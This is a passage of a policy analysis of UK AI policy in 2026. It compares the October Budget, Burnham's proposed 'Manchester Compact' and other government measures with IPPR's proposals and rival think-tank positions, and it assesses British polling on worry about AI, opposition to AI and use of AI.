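IPPR wants both to protect the taxpayer and to reduce the power of large technology companies, and here those aims conflict. Payment by results protects the taxpayer, but it favours suppliers that can afford to wait a year or two for their money, and these tend to be the large companies. A start-up with eight months of cash left would probably not bid. The government chose to help start-ups and bear more of the risk.

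It also let the companies keep the intellectual property they create, so they can sell their products to other customers. Patients may get a better service, and the state may collect some corporation tax. But if a product becomes a worldwide success, the contract itself gives the public no share of the profit. A royalty would have given the public a share, but would also have made the contracts less attractive to the companies and their investors.

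### The October Budget

By the autumn, ministers were talking more about people who might lose from AI. Narayan wanted a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he compared AI to the Industrial Revolution. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them across thousands of mills. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and that the state has a duty to see that people share in the benefits of new technology. He also promised that "we will never leave working people to bear the cost of this change".

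Healey's first Budget, on 28 October, included more than £700 million for AI. He had announced most of it four days earlier in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), where he offered "a distinctively British approach to AI" that would not leave workers behind.

Most of the money went to security:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory | £165 million |
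| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, using AI for cyber defence | £60 million |
| Unit to detect and respond to rogue AI agents | £40 million |
| Cyber security in hospitals, schools and councils | £24 million |
| **Total** | **£479 million** |

That is about two-thirds of the package. By comparison, Healey set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industries and how Britain should prepare. That would total £40 million over four years, as much as he gave the new unit for rogue agents. The government had already set up an AI Economics Institute to study the technology's economic effects, and in August Healey had offered to share evidence with other G7 countries.

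Spending on research makes sense because economists disagree widely about how AI will affect jobs, and it would be hard to design good support for displaced workers without knowing who they are likely to be. But workers who lose their jobs in 2027 will need retraining or income that year, which a research programme does not provide.

Healey also promised that people would feel the benefits "in every postcode". The local measures were investment in chip design in Edinburgh and a centre in Manchester to develop AI talent. Both might do a good deal for their cities, but they do little to support a promise about every postcode. Someone in Warrington or Lanarkshire would be more likely to notice a data centre than either of these measures.

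Healey had little money to spend. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts government debt interest at an average of £14 billion a year more than in the spring forecast, after the conflict in the Middle East pushed up borrowing costs. Healey also ruled out broad-based tax rises. A chancellor in that position has an obvious reason to keep or reinvest any returns from AI investments before thinking about paying them out.

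### Burnham turns to safety

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister on behalf of the Commons select committees. He warned that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plans to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". He also set out his concerns in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

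The compact would have four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have reason to trust that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine" and kept away from people who would misuse it.

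A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, had made the subject urgent. Burnham said the attack's speed and character suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The weekend before, he had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research.

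Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, called this a major shift in tone, since Burnham had earlier said he needed persuading to have an AI minister in Cabinet. Khan also pointed out that Burnham had not committed to new laws on AI. Narayan had said in October that the government would legislate "wherever necessary", and ministers plan to pass a cyber security bill covering essential services and data centres. Neither Narayan's statement nor the cyber security bill fulfils Labour's 2024 promise of an AI bill.

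Burnham responded to the attack by promising more safety. Powell and Jung support that too, but doubt that it can win people over without visible benefits. The fourth guardrail comes closest to promising such benefits, but Burnham announced no way of enforcing it. The new committee could matter more in practice, because it could repair some of the fragmentation the prime minister caused in July if he uses it to settle arguments between departments.

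Kendall, by then a backbench Labour MP, published an essay on the same day, *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026). She said that AI had not so far been a top priority for government, a judgement that covers her own time as technology secretary. She agreed with Burnham about human control, but argued that British laws alone could not deal with the worst risks because the most powerful models come from the United States and China.

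She therefore wanted Britain to gain influence by building more AI of its own. By her figures, American venture capitalists invested $194 billion in AI in the previous year, more than six times as much as the EU and the UK combined. She said Healey had found £6 billion for shipbuilding and asked what similar support could do for AI. She also called for a target for public purchases of British technology and a named AI minister in every department. Kendall thought jobs were arguably a more immediate concern than the existential risks then dominating the debate. Her main criticism of the government is still that it has not done enough of what she was already doing in April.

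### How the measures compare with IPPR's proposals

Powell and Jung's guide has nine priorities in four areas. The table compares them with the main measures that ministers announced or continued between April and December 2026. Some of this work began before IPPR published its report, and it is unclear whether the government replied to IPPR, so a match is not evidence that ministers took the idea from IPPR.

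| IPPR's priority | Closest government measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering AI** | | |
| Put AI engineers in schools, hospitals and councils | Trials that began before the report | Partly adopted |
| Use public contracts to pull innovation towards public needs | £100 million competition | Partly adopted |
| Create markets through regulation | None among the main measures | Absent |
| **Preparing sectors** | | |
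| Fix the specific obstacles in each sector | £200 million for business skills and adoption | Partly adopted |
| Set standards and clarify liability | Planned consultation on cyber breaches; work on technical standards | Partly adopted |
| **Rebalancing power** | | |
| Enforce competition rules | None among the main measures | Absent |
| Support alternatives to frontier models | Investment in British chips and AI companies | Partly adopted |
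| **Sharing the gains** | | |
| Favour augmentation over automation | Research on jobs, but no change in incentives | Absent |
| Give the public a stake in windfalls | State-owned stakes, with no clear route to households | Partly adopted |

Ministers have been more willing to steer AI by spending money than by writing rules. Burnham's third guardrail has a similar purpose to the compulsory audits that Powell and Jung proposed, but he would pursue it through international agreement and has asked companies to work with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. This might make the most powerful models safer, but it would do little to create a market for private auditors or to address unreliable health apps.

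The measures for preparing sectors are broader than those IPPR had in mind. A general fund for business skills won't help a hospital work out who is liable when an AI tool misreads a scan. The consultation planned for 2027 will cover liability, but only for cyber breaches. After the Budget, Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the firm Valliance, told Koopman that businesses still needed clearer guidance.

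Ministers are responding to the power of the big AI companies by building up British ones. This could give customers more choice in time, but it places no new limits on the companies that already dominate. Some of the new measures depend on those companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models at the new biosecurity laboratory, twice what the state is putting into it. Burnham also needs their cooperation for his compact. This dependence may make it harder for the government to support a tough competition case against them.

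The governments have fallen furthest short on sharing the gains. The payroll tax still favours equipment over people, and neither the Budget's AI package nor the August scheme rewards a company for keeping people in work. The state owns stakes in AI companies through the Sovereign AI Fund, and Healey gave the fund another £60 million, but it is unclear whether any minister has committed to paying the returns to the public, as IPPR asked. Narayan's promise to workers is about protecting them from losses, and a government could keep it through retraining and more generous unemployment benefits without paying a dividend.

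## Rival answers: faster adoption, freer markets, or limits on AI

Three months after IPPR, the Tony Blair Institute also used the word "techlash" but explained it differently. Its paper *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) argues that people distrust AI largely because they distrust the governments that are supposed to manage it. The cost of living is high and public services are failing, so many voters doubt that ministers could handle another economic upheaval. AI has also intensified worries people already had about jobs, energy bills and children's safety online.

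The institute's remedy is to show that government works. Ministers would start with a few narrow AI tools that staff can add to existing systems without wider reform, in services that people use often. Each success would earn some trust, which could help ministers with the harder job of redesigning the institutions themselves. Meanwhile, they would build up AI assurance (the testing, auditing and certification of AI systems) and try out help for displaced workers before large job losses appear.

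In September the institute returned to the subject after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left the AI company Anthropic and accused developers of gambling with people's lives. Koopman (2026) reported in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'* that the institute called for a much bigger system of independent testing, but warned that countries could lose growth and security by "doing less" with AI.

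The weakest part of this case is the evidence for the diagnosis. The institute reports that about three-quarters of people in India and Nigeria trust AI, while trust is low in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. But these countries differ in many ways besides the quality of their governments, including how many people do the office work that AI threatens. A better test would be whether Britons who trust the government more also trust AI more, but the institute doesn't report one. Its own earlier polling points to another cause. *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (Tony Blair Institute, 2025) found that the main barrier to using AI was distrust of its answers, which a better-run council would not fix.

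The plan for quick successes also has a problem that the institute partly admits. It wants tools that sit on top of existing systems, yet it warns that AI layered onto broken systems will expose their faults. An AI receptionist that immediately answered every call to a doctor's surgery would please patients only briefly, because the surgery would have no more appointments to offer than before.

### The comparison with nuclear power

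The institute uses the history of nuclear power to show the harm a techlash could do. It argues that after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, public fear and hasty political decisions contributed to decades of stagnation. As a result, many countries lost a source of cheap, clean energy. It thinks bans on new data centres could hold back AI in the same way.

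This is a fair account of some countries. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum the year after Chernobyl, and Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power after Fukushima. It fits others less well. American utilities were cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, because construction costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. France kept building reactors through the 1980s.

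The Thatcher government withdrew nuclear stations from the sale of the electricity industry in 1989 because private investors did not want to take on their costs. Ministers approved a new plant at Hinkley Point five years after Fukushima, and it has since run years late and billions of pounds over budget. Fear of nuclear power also held it back, partly by leading to stricter and more expensive safety rules, but in Britain cost looks like the bigger obstacle.

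Even where the comparison holds, it supports safety campaigners' case as much as the institute's, because the backlash followed accidents. Anyone who wants AI to spread and believes a single disaster could set it back for decades has good reason to support binding safety rules now. The institute wants more testing but says not every country needs a comprehensive law.

Its example of a blunt restriction in Europe is Ireland, where the authorities largely stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin for several years. That pause was closer to a moratorium than anything in IPPR's report, but it was reasonable given the grid Ireland had. Data centres had grown to use about a fifth of the country's electricity, and the grid could not safely supply every new one that applied. As the institute would argue, a more capable government might have expanded the grid sooner.

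### Where Blair and IPPR part

IPPR and the Tony Blair Institute agree on a good deal. Both want people to see AI improving ordinary services, both want support for workers to begin before the job losses do, and both dislike moratoriums. The institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* argues for a national open-source AI lab, which is close to what Powell and Jung want for open models. Like them, the institute expects that unless policy changes, unemployment and the concentration of wealth will rise while income tax brings in less.

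They disagree about power and ownership. Powell and Jung would use competition law against the biggest technology companies. The institute lists the concentration of AI in a few firms among the public's worries but proposes nothing to reduce it. Readers may reasonably notice this omission because the institute's largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle rents out computing power for AI.

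On ownership, the Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Disruption Is Inevitable. British Prosperity Is Not* (2026) praises the Sovereign AI Fund for backing British winners but does not suggest paying its returns to citizens. It would instead spread the profits through pensions. British pension funds put only 1% of their money into private British companies, and the institute argues that a larger share would give start-ups capital and pensioners better returns. The gains would then go mostly to people with large pensions, whereas a citizens' dividend would pay just as much to someone with no pension, who may also be at greater risk of losing work.

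### The free-market case

Free-market economists see less need for either scheme, because they expect competition to share out the gains. Suppose an accountant charges £300 for a tax return that costs £250 to prepare, and AI cuts the cost to £100. The first firm to use AI can keep charging £300 and make £200 on each return. Once its rivals have the same tool, they will undercut each other to win customers until the price is not far above £100. Customers then get most of the saving without government intervention.

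They also spend that saving on other things, which creates work elsewhere. The Adam Smith Institute's *Embrace AI to kickstart 4th industrial revolution* uses the term "Luddite Fallacy" for the mistaken belief that people and machines compete for a fixed number of jobs. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* accepts the reasoning but warns that governments and central banks may be too slow to deal with the disruption. An accountant who loses a job this year, for example, gains little from cheaper tax returns.

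No British free-market think tank appears to have answered IPPR directly. The closest reply is *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), which Mani Basharzad of the Institute of Economic Affairs wrote for FEE, an American free-market foundation. Basharzad was answering "We Must Act Now", a letter in which economists as far apart as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen called for urgent preparation for AI.

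Basharzad objects that every prediction in the letter depends on the word "could", and argues that governments should intervene when they can point to a market failure and do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread harm. In Basharzad's view, rules written for imagined problems discourage innovation and protect established companies from new competitors, which often can't afford to comply. Basharzad blames high youth unemployment in Britain on government policy, including the rise in employers' national insurance. IPPR could agree with part of that, since a cut in the tax on employing people would also reduce the incentive to automate.

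The advice to wait is less convincing. Basharzad quotes the economist John Cochrane's remark that AI is visible everywhere "except in productivity and labor statistics". Cochrane was adapting Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers, and American productivity growth picked up about eight years later. So the lack of an effect in the statistics is weak evidence that none is coming.

Waiting also makes more sense for some policies than for others. A badly designed licensing rule would keep new companies out from the day it took effect, even if the danger never came. An unneeded retraining scheme would cost fairly little, but if ministers began designing one only after a wave of layoffs, it would arrive too late for many of those laid off.

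#### Whether competition reaches the AI companies

The price of a tax return falls in the example because any accountant can buy the tool. Suppose £20 of the £100 cost is the fee for the AI, and only one company sells the AI. That company could raise its fee to £120. The accountants would still compete, but each return would cost them £200, and the AI company would have taken £100 of the £150 that customers might have saved.

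OECD research suggests that the distinction between using AI and developing it matters. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found no significant link between using older, non-generative kinds of AI and gaining market power, which fits the free-market view. Among companies that develop AI, however, those with more AI patents tended to increase their markups (the gap between price and cost) faster. In a separate policy brief, the OECD notes that forecasts of large productivity gains assume wide access to affordable AI, and so depend on customers being able to switch suppliers cheaply.

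British businesses already have some trouble doing so. Powell and Jung cite the competition regulator's finding that concentration among cloud providers, which rent out the computing power behind most AI, raises costs and reduces choice for their customers. IPPR returned to the point in August with *Bottleneck Britain*, in which Powell presents competition as a way to spread the gains from AI. Powell concedes that the technology giants earned much of their success, but wants the regulator to use its powers so that smaller rivals can grow. IPPR and the free-market economists both rely on competition here, but they disagree about whether enough of it exists already and whether a regulator can add to it without doing harm.

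#### Whether ministers can choose

Free-market writers have long doubted that ministers can pick technologies or investments well. In the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Robot tax would damage UK investment*, research fellow Len Shackleton warns against "premature and damaging policy interventions". He was similarly wary of Labour's National Wealth Fund in 2024.

Fletcher (2026), in *Broad church conservatism can't handle AI*, makes a more interesting version of the argument, accepting that a state can direct technology well but doubting that the British state can. He thinks Britain must choose between going for growth and a gradual, state-directed approach because it can no longer afford both. In his view, Singapore can shape AI as it likes because it has had years of consistent government and strategic planning, and has large savings and a strong industrial base. Britain has none of these,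 though it has talented people and lighter regulation than the EU. IPPR would find his doubt about the British state hard to dismiss, since Powell and Jung admit that officials have little capacity for the most ambitious kind of procurement the pair recommend.

Employers, though, want ministers to intervene. *The Adoption Decade* (2026), by the CBI and Oliver Wyman, calls for "decisive government action" to remove the practical barriers that keep companies from using AI.

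### The case for limits

Campaigners for limits reject the assumption, shared by IPPR, Blair and the free-market economists, that AI should spread. They have no common programme, and a public share in the profits would do different things for each of them.

PauseAI wants an international agreement to stop the training of more powerful general-purpose models until developers know how to make them safe. ControlAI lobbies MPs for binding rules on the most powerful systems and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Pull the Plug, which joined PauseAI's march in London in February, also campaigns against the current race to build AI. Supporters of a pause argue that a system beyond human control could do irreversible harm, and that competing companies have reasons to take risks. After Coxon resigned, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both backed calls to "pace" the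 development of the most advanced models, according to Koopman.

A dividend of £500 a year would not make AI models safer. It might make the problem slightly worse, because every household, as well as the Treasury, would have a financial interest in AI companies growing quickly.

MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, wants a regulator able to compel companies to hand over models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. At present the AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so a developer that wanted to hide a problem could refuse to hand over its model.

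Ministers reply that Britain cannot slow AI by itself. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that a law to slow it would cut the country off from the best models without restraining the United States or China, as Mills (2026) reported in *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models*. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) agrees that global guardrails need both countries to take part.

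This is a strong objection to a British pause, but PauseAI is asking for an international one. *Responsible AI*, from the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility, likewise argues that any hope of slowing AI must come from international cooperation. The objection is weaker against the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed regulator, which could set conditions for releasing a model in Britain without trying to stop research abroad. Some companies might then release their models late in Britain or not at all, and ministers would have to decide how much delay they could accept. They would also need to agree on the dangers. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) finds that the government is struggling to decide how far its rules should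 go.

#### Authors, children and neighbours

Authors and artists object that AI companies copied their work without asking. Writers generally want the right to refuse such use and to be paid if they agree to it. Powell and Jung count a protest book by 10,000 authors among the signs of backlash. In March 2026 ministers declined to create a broad copyright exception for AI training, but they left the legal position unsettled.

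A dividend would give them neither. It would pay a novelist whose books helped train a model the same as a neighbour who had never written anything, whether or not the novelist had consented. Licence fees would come closer to answering her complaint, but they would also raise costs for the AI companies in which the state owns stakes, leaving less to share with everyone else. In June, the Tony Blair Institute warned that poorly designed copyright rules would put British start-ups at a disadvantage.

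Child-safety groups are concerned with what a product does. If a chatbot encourages a thirteen-year-old to hurt herself, her parents want the company to change it, test it properly or keep children off it, and a yearly payment does none of this. More of the rival camps could agree on child safety than on any other issue. The Tony Blair Institute opposes broad online restrictions because they could threaten free expression, but it supports targeted rules to protect children and to deal with fraud and intimate images shared without consent.

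The difficulty with data centres is often physical. Suppose a local substation can supply another 50 megawatts and a data centre reserves 45 of them. A housing developer that needs 10 then has to wait for an upgrade, and paying everyone in the town would not shorten that wait.

Even so, the Labour MP Liam Byrne hopes sharing the wealth can help. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) calls for a "National AI Dividend Fund" after a summer in which both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican governor of Texas demanded a halt to new data centres. The fund might win over residents whose main objection is that the profits go elsewhere. IPPR's proposal to make data centres shift their demand away from peak hours would do more for people worried about the grid, as would the Blair institute's suggestion that the centres generate and store power on site.

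#### IPPR's reply

Powell and Jung could accept most of this. They call work on safety and governance "essential" but say it is not enough, because people must also see benefits before they accept the remaining risks.

That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks the risks are ordinary, like those of cars or medicines, but a poor one to PauseAI. Powell and Jung weaken it further by writing that nobody can be certain of making the latest models safe. They treat opposition as a political problem that could hinder an ambitious AI programme, while PauseAI sees it as the correct response to a real danger. If PauseAI is right, a government that calmed the public would remove one of the few pressures on companies to slow down.

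### What the disagreements turn on

Some of these disputes are about values, such as whether a novelist should be able to keep her books out of a training set, and no survey could settle them. Much of the rest depends on facts. Basharzad's advice to wait is sensible only if AI has so far done little to British jobs, and IPPR expected significant disruption within a year. The need for a public stake depends on how much of the gain reaches customers as lower prices rather than staying with the companies that own the models.

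The Blair institute and IPPR both assume that people will object to AI less if they see it improve a service, and IPPR assumes that a share of the profits would also help. Neither approach would work well if most opponents have worries that better services and extra money don't address, so both depend on what people in Britain object to and how strongly. Sharing the profits also depends on whether a fund of a few hundred million pounds could pay enough for a household to notice. For those who want limits, the hardest question is whether British rules can reduce the danger from models that American and Chinese companies build, or can only decide who in Britain may use them.

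## How far British opinion has turned against AI

Powell and Jung use "techlash" for several things that need not happen together. A retired teacher might tell a pollster that AI worries her, yet vote according to the state of the NHS, never go on a march, and ask ChatGPT for recipes. She would count as part of a techlash in a survey of worry, but by hardly any other measure. IPPR's warning depends on worry leading people like her to care more about AI than about other issues, organise against it, and eventually push politicians into bans. British polls clearly show that worry has grown, but there is much less evidence of the later steps.

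### IPPR's main figure

Powell and Jung wrote that the British public "now" saw AI as one of the top three risks for humanity. They put it third at 34%, behind climate change (49%) and war (48%), and up from tenth in 2022. The figures come from a poll for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, which published it in January 2025. The polling company Public First surveyed 2,011 people online about extreme risks, AI and biotechnology from 28 October to 5 November 2024 (Murphy, 2025, *New Polling for the Center for Long Term Resilience (CLTR)*).

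The figure was 17 months old when IPPR wrote "now". The three percentages add up to more than 100, so people could choose several risks, and 34% is not the share who put AI first.

The poll can't show that worry was still rising in April 2026 either, because its two readings are from 2022 and late 2024. A rank is also a poor measure of change, because AI can climb the list when people stop worrying about something else, such as pandemics.

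Other polls confirm that worry rose after 2022, but their results depend heavily on the question. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* reports that the share of Britons choosing AI or robots as a likely cause of human extinction more than doubled in the 15 months after February 2022, a period that included ChatGPT's release. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked people to name three likely causes of extinction without giving them a list, and they named AI about as often as natural disasters.

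| Poll | Date | What people did | Chose or named AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2016 | Chose up to three causes of extinction | 5% |
| YouGov | February 2022 | Same question | 7% |
| YouGov | 2023 | Same question | 17% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2024 | Named three causes of extinction, unprompted | 9% |
| Public First | Late 2024 | Chose top risks for humanity | 34% |

Only the three YouGov readings are comparable with one another, so the difference between the last two rows does not show that fear of AI almost quadrupled within a year.

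### Worry has grown

The best evidence of a recent rise in concern is a survey that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published three months after IPPR's report. The share of people in Great Britain who thought AI brought more risks than benefits was 26% in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. The June survey had 3,510 respondents, whom the ONS had picked at random from people who took part in its earlier surveys. With a sample that size, chance alone might move the result by about two points either way, which is too little to explain a 13-point rise.

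The ONS defines AI for people before asking these questions, and it changed the definition between August 2024 and June 2026, for instance by adding self-driving vehicles to the examples. This makes the answers from those two dates harder to compare. For a second question, the definition was the same in August 2025 and June 2026, and the share who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 20% to 27%. In November 2023 it was 14%.

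Powell and Jung were therefore right that worry was rising, even though the poll they cited couldn't show it.

The share of people who thought AI would benefit them changed little between November 2023 and June 2026, from 38% to 36%, while the undecided share fell from 47% to 37%. The ONS surveys different people each time, so individuals may have changed their views in any direction, but the simplest explanation is that people who had no view of AI are forming one, usually an unfavourable one.

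King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) has more detail on jobs. Its pollsters surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over from 16 April, the day IPPR published its report, to 22 April. Asked how worried they were about "the economic impact of job losses caused by AI", 69% said they were worried, including 28% who were very worried. The question was worded as if AI would cause job losses, which probably raised the figure. In another question, 57% said AI would destroy far more jobs than it created and lead to widespread unemployment. Apart from "don't know", the only other option was that AI would create at least as many jobs as it destroyed, so no answer suited people who expected a modest net loss.

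People are less worried about their own jobs. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), King's College London's summary of the study, reports that 38% of workers are worried about AI replacing them, while 55% are not.

The same study has the figures that best support IPPR's case. Asked who would gain economically from AI, 65% of the public said mainly wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought society would share the benefits fairly. Most employers also said the gains would go mainly to investors and large companies. This supports IPPR's view that people expect to be left out, but it doesn't show whether a payment would make them less hostile. King's plans to repeat the survey, but this first wave can't show a trend.

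Several other polls have the same limitation or a worse one. The Tony Blair Institute wrote in July 2026 that 45% of British adults saw AI as a risk to society and 16% as an opportunity, but it gave no sample size or date. The numbers may come from the polling behind its *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), published the previous September. The fourth wave of the government's own tracker, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) from DSIT, the technology department that Burnham abolished, came out in December 2024, before most of the period in dispute. A far larger survey by DSIT (2026) questioned 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 63% saw job losses as a risk of AI and 74% thought AI's information might be inaccurate, but this survey was also in its first year.

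The autumn polls suggest that worry continued to grow. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026 after a week of public warnings about the technology. A poll taken in such a week partly reflects the news, so some of the extra worry may fade. The ONS finished its survey in June, so those warnings can't explain the rise it found. Also in September, Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety in Britain about technology in general, rather than AI specifically, in the tenth edition of its Global Trends survey.

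### Worry and rejection

IPPR's main fear is that people will reject AI altogether. Pollsters have asked about this in several ways, with very different results. The highest figure comes from a survey of more than 2,000 adults by the pollster Opinium for the innovation charity Nesta, reported in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025).

| Answer | Poll | Share |
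|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous and the public sector should not use it | Nesta, in Horton | 41% |
| Would not trust AI with any task | ONS | 32% |
| Strongly agree that they would rather avoid AI | King's College London | 22% |
| Strongly disagree that they will use AI in future | King's College London | 15% |
| AI has no benefits for society | DSIT | 11% |

Between a tenth and two-fifths of the public rejects AI, depending on the wording. The Nesta statement combines two claims, and someone who agreed that AI was dangerous may have accepted the other without much thought. None of these results comes with an earlier figure for comparison, so they don't show whether rejection is spreading. When the ONS asked about AI's risks and benefits, the most common answer, chosen by 43%, was that they are equal.

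IPPR and the Blair institute should worry about the Nesta result, because they want to win people over in the same services where 41% would rather not have AI at all. Older people may be easier to persuade than that result suggests. Only 16% of people aged 70 and over told the ONS that AI would benefit them, the lowest share of any age group. But 29% of people that age would trust it with medical diagnosis and treatment decisions, compared with 13% of those under 30. An AI tool that visibly helped in a hospital might change some of their minds.

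Much of the hostility is towards companies. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. In DSIT's survey, 35% trusted big technology companies to keep their personal data safe, compared with 60% for government departments and 73% for the NHS. These figures don't fit well with the Blair institute's theory that people distrust AI largely because they distrust government. But looking after data is a narrower job than managing an economic upheaval, and only 40% told Nesta's pollsters they trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly.

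Most people also want AI to be regulated. Powell and Jung cite a December 2025 release from the Ada Lovelace Institute in which nearly nine in ten supported independent regulation. King's asked whether the state should regulate AI companies closely even if that slowed development, and 66% said yes. The two professors who presented the King's findings interpreted them differently. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist, said that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI". Bobby Duffy, who runs the university's Policy Institute, thought the public's instinct was to move more carefully, which fits the 66% better.

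NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a November 2024 survey for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, which asked separately about AI in fields such as policing, healthcare and finance because opinions vary so much between them. Someone may welcome AI that reads scans but object to AI that decides benefit claims, and would have to average those views to answer a single question about "AI".

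#### Using AI anyway

Distrust has not stopped people from using AI. In DSIT's survey, 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. Three-quarters of these users, or about 44% of all adults, used it at least weekly. By October 2026 the share of adults using AI weekly was about half, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. The two surveys used different methods, but together they suggest that use was rising while opinion worsened.

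In the King's survey, 48% said they would rather avoid AI, but only 26% said they would not use it in future. Even if all of the 26% were among the 48%, at least 22% of respondents would rather avoid AI but have not ruled out using it.

Employers can't be the main reason people use AI, though they may be forcing some to, because 83% of the generative AI users in DSIT's survey had used it for personal purposes and only 54% for work. People can also use AI without approving of it, just as they complain about social media while still using it. But such wide use makes a ban less likely, because half the country would lose something it uses every week.

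### How much AI matters to people

People can worry about AI and still think other issues matter more. AI was not among the eight issues people chose most often when the ONS asked in June 2026 about the important issues facing the country. The cost of living came first, chosen by 88%, followed by the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%). Crime, immigration, employment, climate change and housing came next, each chosen by more than half.

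The share of people choosing employment, which rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% two years later, may partly reflect worry about AI. But the ONS didn't ask why people chose employment, and a weak job market would have raised the share even without AI.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues also found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that AI ranks low when people compare it with other issues. They want the public to put more pressure on governments over AI, and argue that warnings about human extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation.

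An American poll shows that people can think AI is dangerous without treating it as a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction prioritised other issues.

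This may sound absurd, but a rent increase has a known date, unlike extinction. Most British workers don't yet think AI threatens their own jobs. If that changed, AI would become a cost-of-living issue, which makes Powell and Jung's prediction that a visible shock to jobs could unite AI's opponents plausible.

### Marches, boycotts and planning objections

Organised opposition has grown from almost nothing. The Tony Blair Institute reports that hundreds of people joined the March Against the Machines in London in February 2026, compared with a few dozen at a protest by the same organisers in 2025. (Some accounts place the march in March, possibly because the article Powell and Jung cite about the protests is dated 9 March.) The institute calls it one of the largest anti-AI protests so far, but it was small by British standards. When farmers protested in Westminster about inheritance tax in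 November 2024, police estimated the crowd at about 13,000.

The protest book that Powell and Jung mention involved far more people, about 10,000 authors. Adding a name takes less effort than marching through London, but these authors shared a profession, a specific grievance and a demand that ministers could meet. This kind of opposition is easier to sustain than a general dislike of AI.

QuitGPT is weaker evidence of a backlash against the technology, because someone can join the boycott by cancelling ChatGPT and still use a rival chatbot. Euronews (2026) lists it among the anti-AI movements starting to form, but the campaign page that Powell and Jung cite is about a deal between ChatGPT's maker and the Trump administration over what the campaign calls killer robots.

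Opposition has the most room to grow around data centres, because every new site has neighbours, most of whom have never had to think about one before. Byrne writes that Britain already has at least 500 data centres, and that another 183 are under construction or in the planning system. By a separate count, 315 projects have applied to connect to the grid, though some are probably speculative or duplicates. One proposal, Elsham Tech Park near Scunthorpe, could cover 1.76 million square metres, or about 250 football pitches.

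The disputes so far have mostly been about land. Councils refused permission for data centres on green-belt sites at Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire and Iver in Buckinghamshire, and Angela Rayner, then the minister in charge of planning, overruled them. Residents who want to keep fields between their village and the next would have objected to a warehouse too. But they could come to oppose AI if they conclude that ministers will give up their fields for it, which is roughly how IPPR expects particular grievances to spread.

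### Votes and policy

Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, which groups people by how they think and feel about AI, makes the boldest claim about votes, describing anxiety about AI as "reshaping the electoral map". Labour had lost between 13 and 24 percentage points in every region since the 2024 election, and the voters who had left were much more concerned about AI than those who had stayed.

That comparison doesn't show that AI drove anyone away. People who abandon a governing party tend to be gloomier about many things, such as prices and public services, so they are probably gloomier about AI too. To show an effect, Diffusion would need to compare voters who felt the same about the economy and the government but differently about AI. AI also ranks so low among people's priorities that it is unlikely to explain much of a swing this large.

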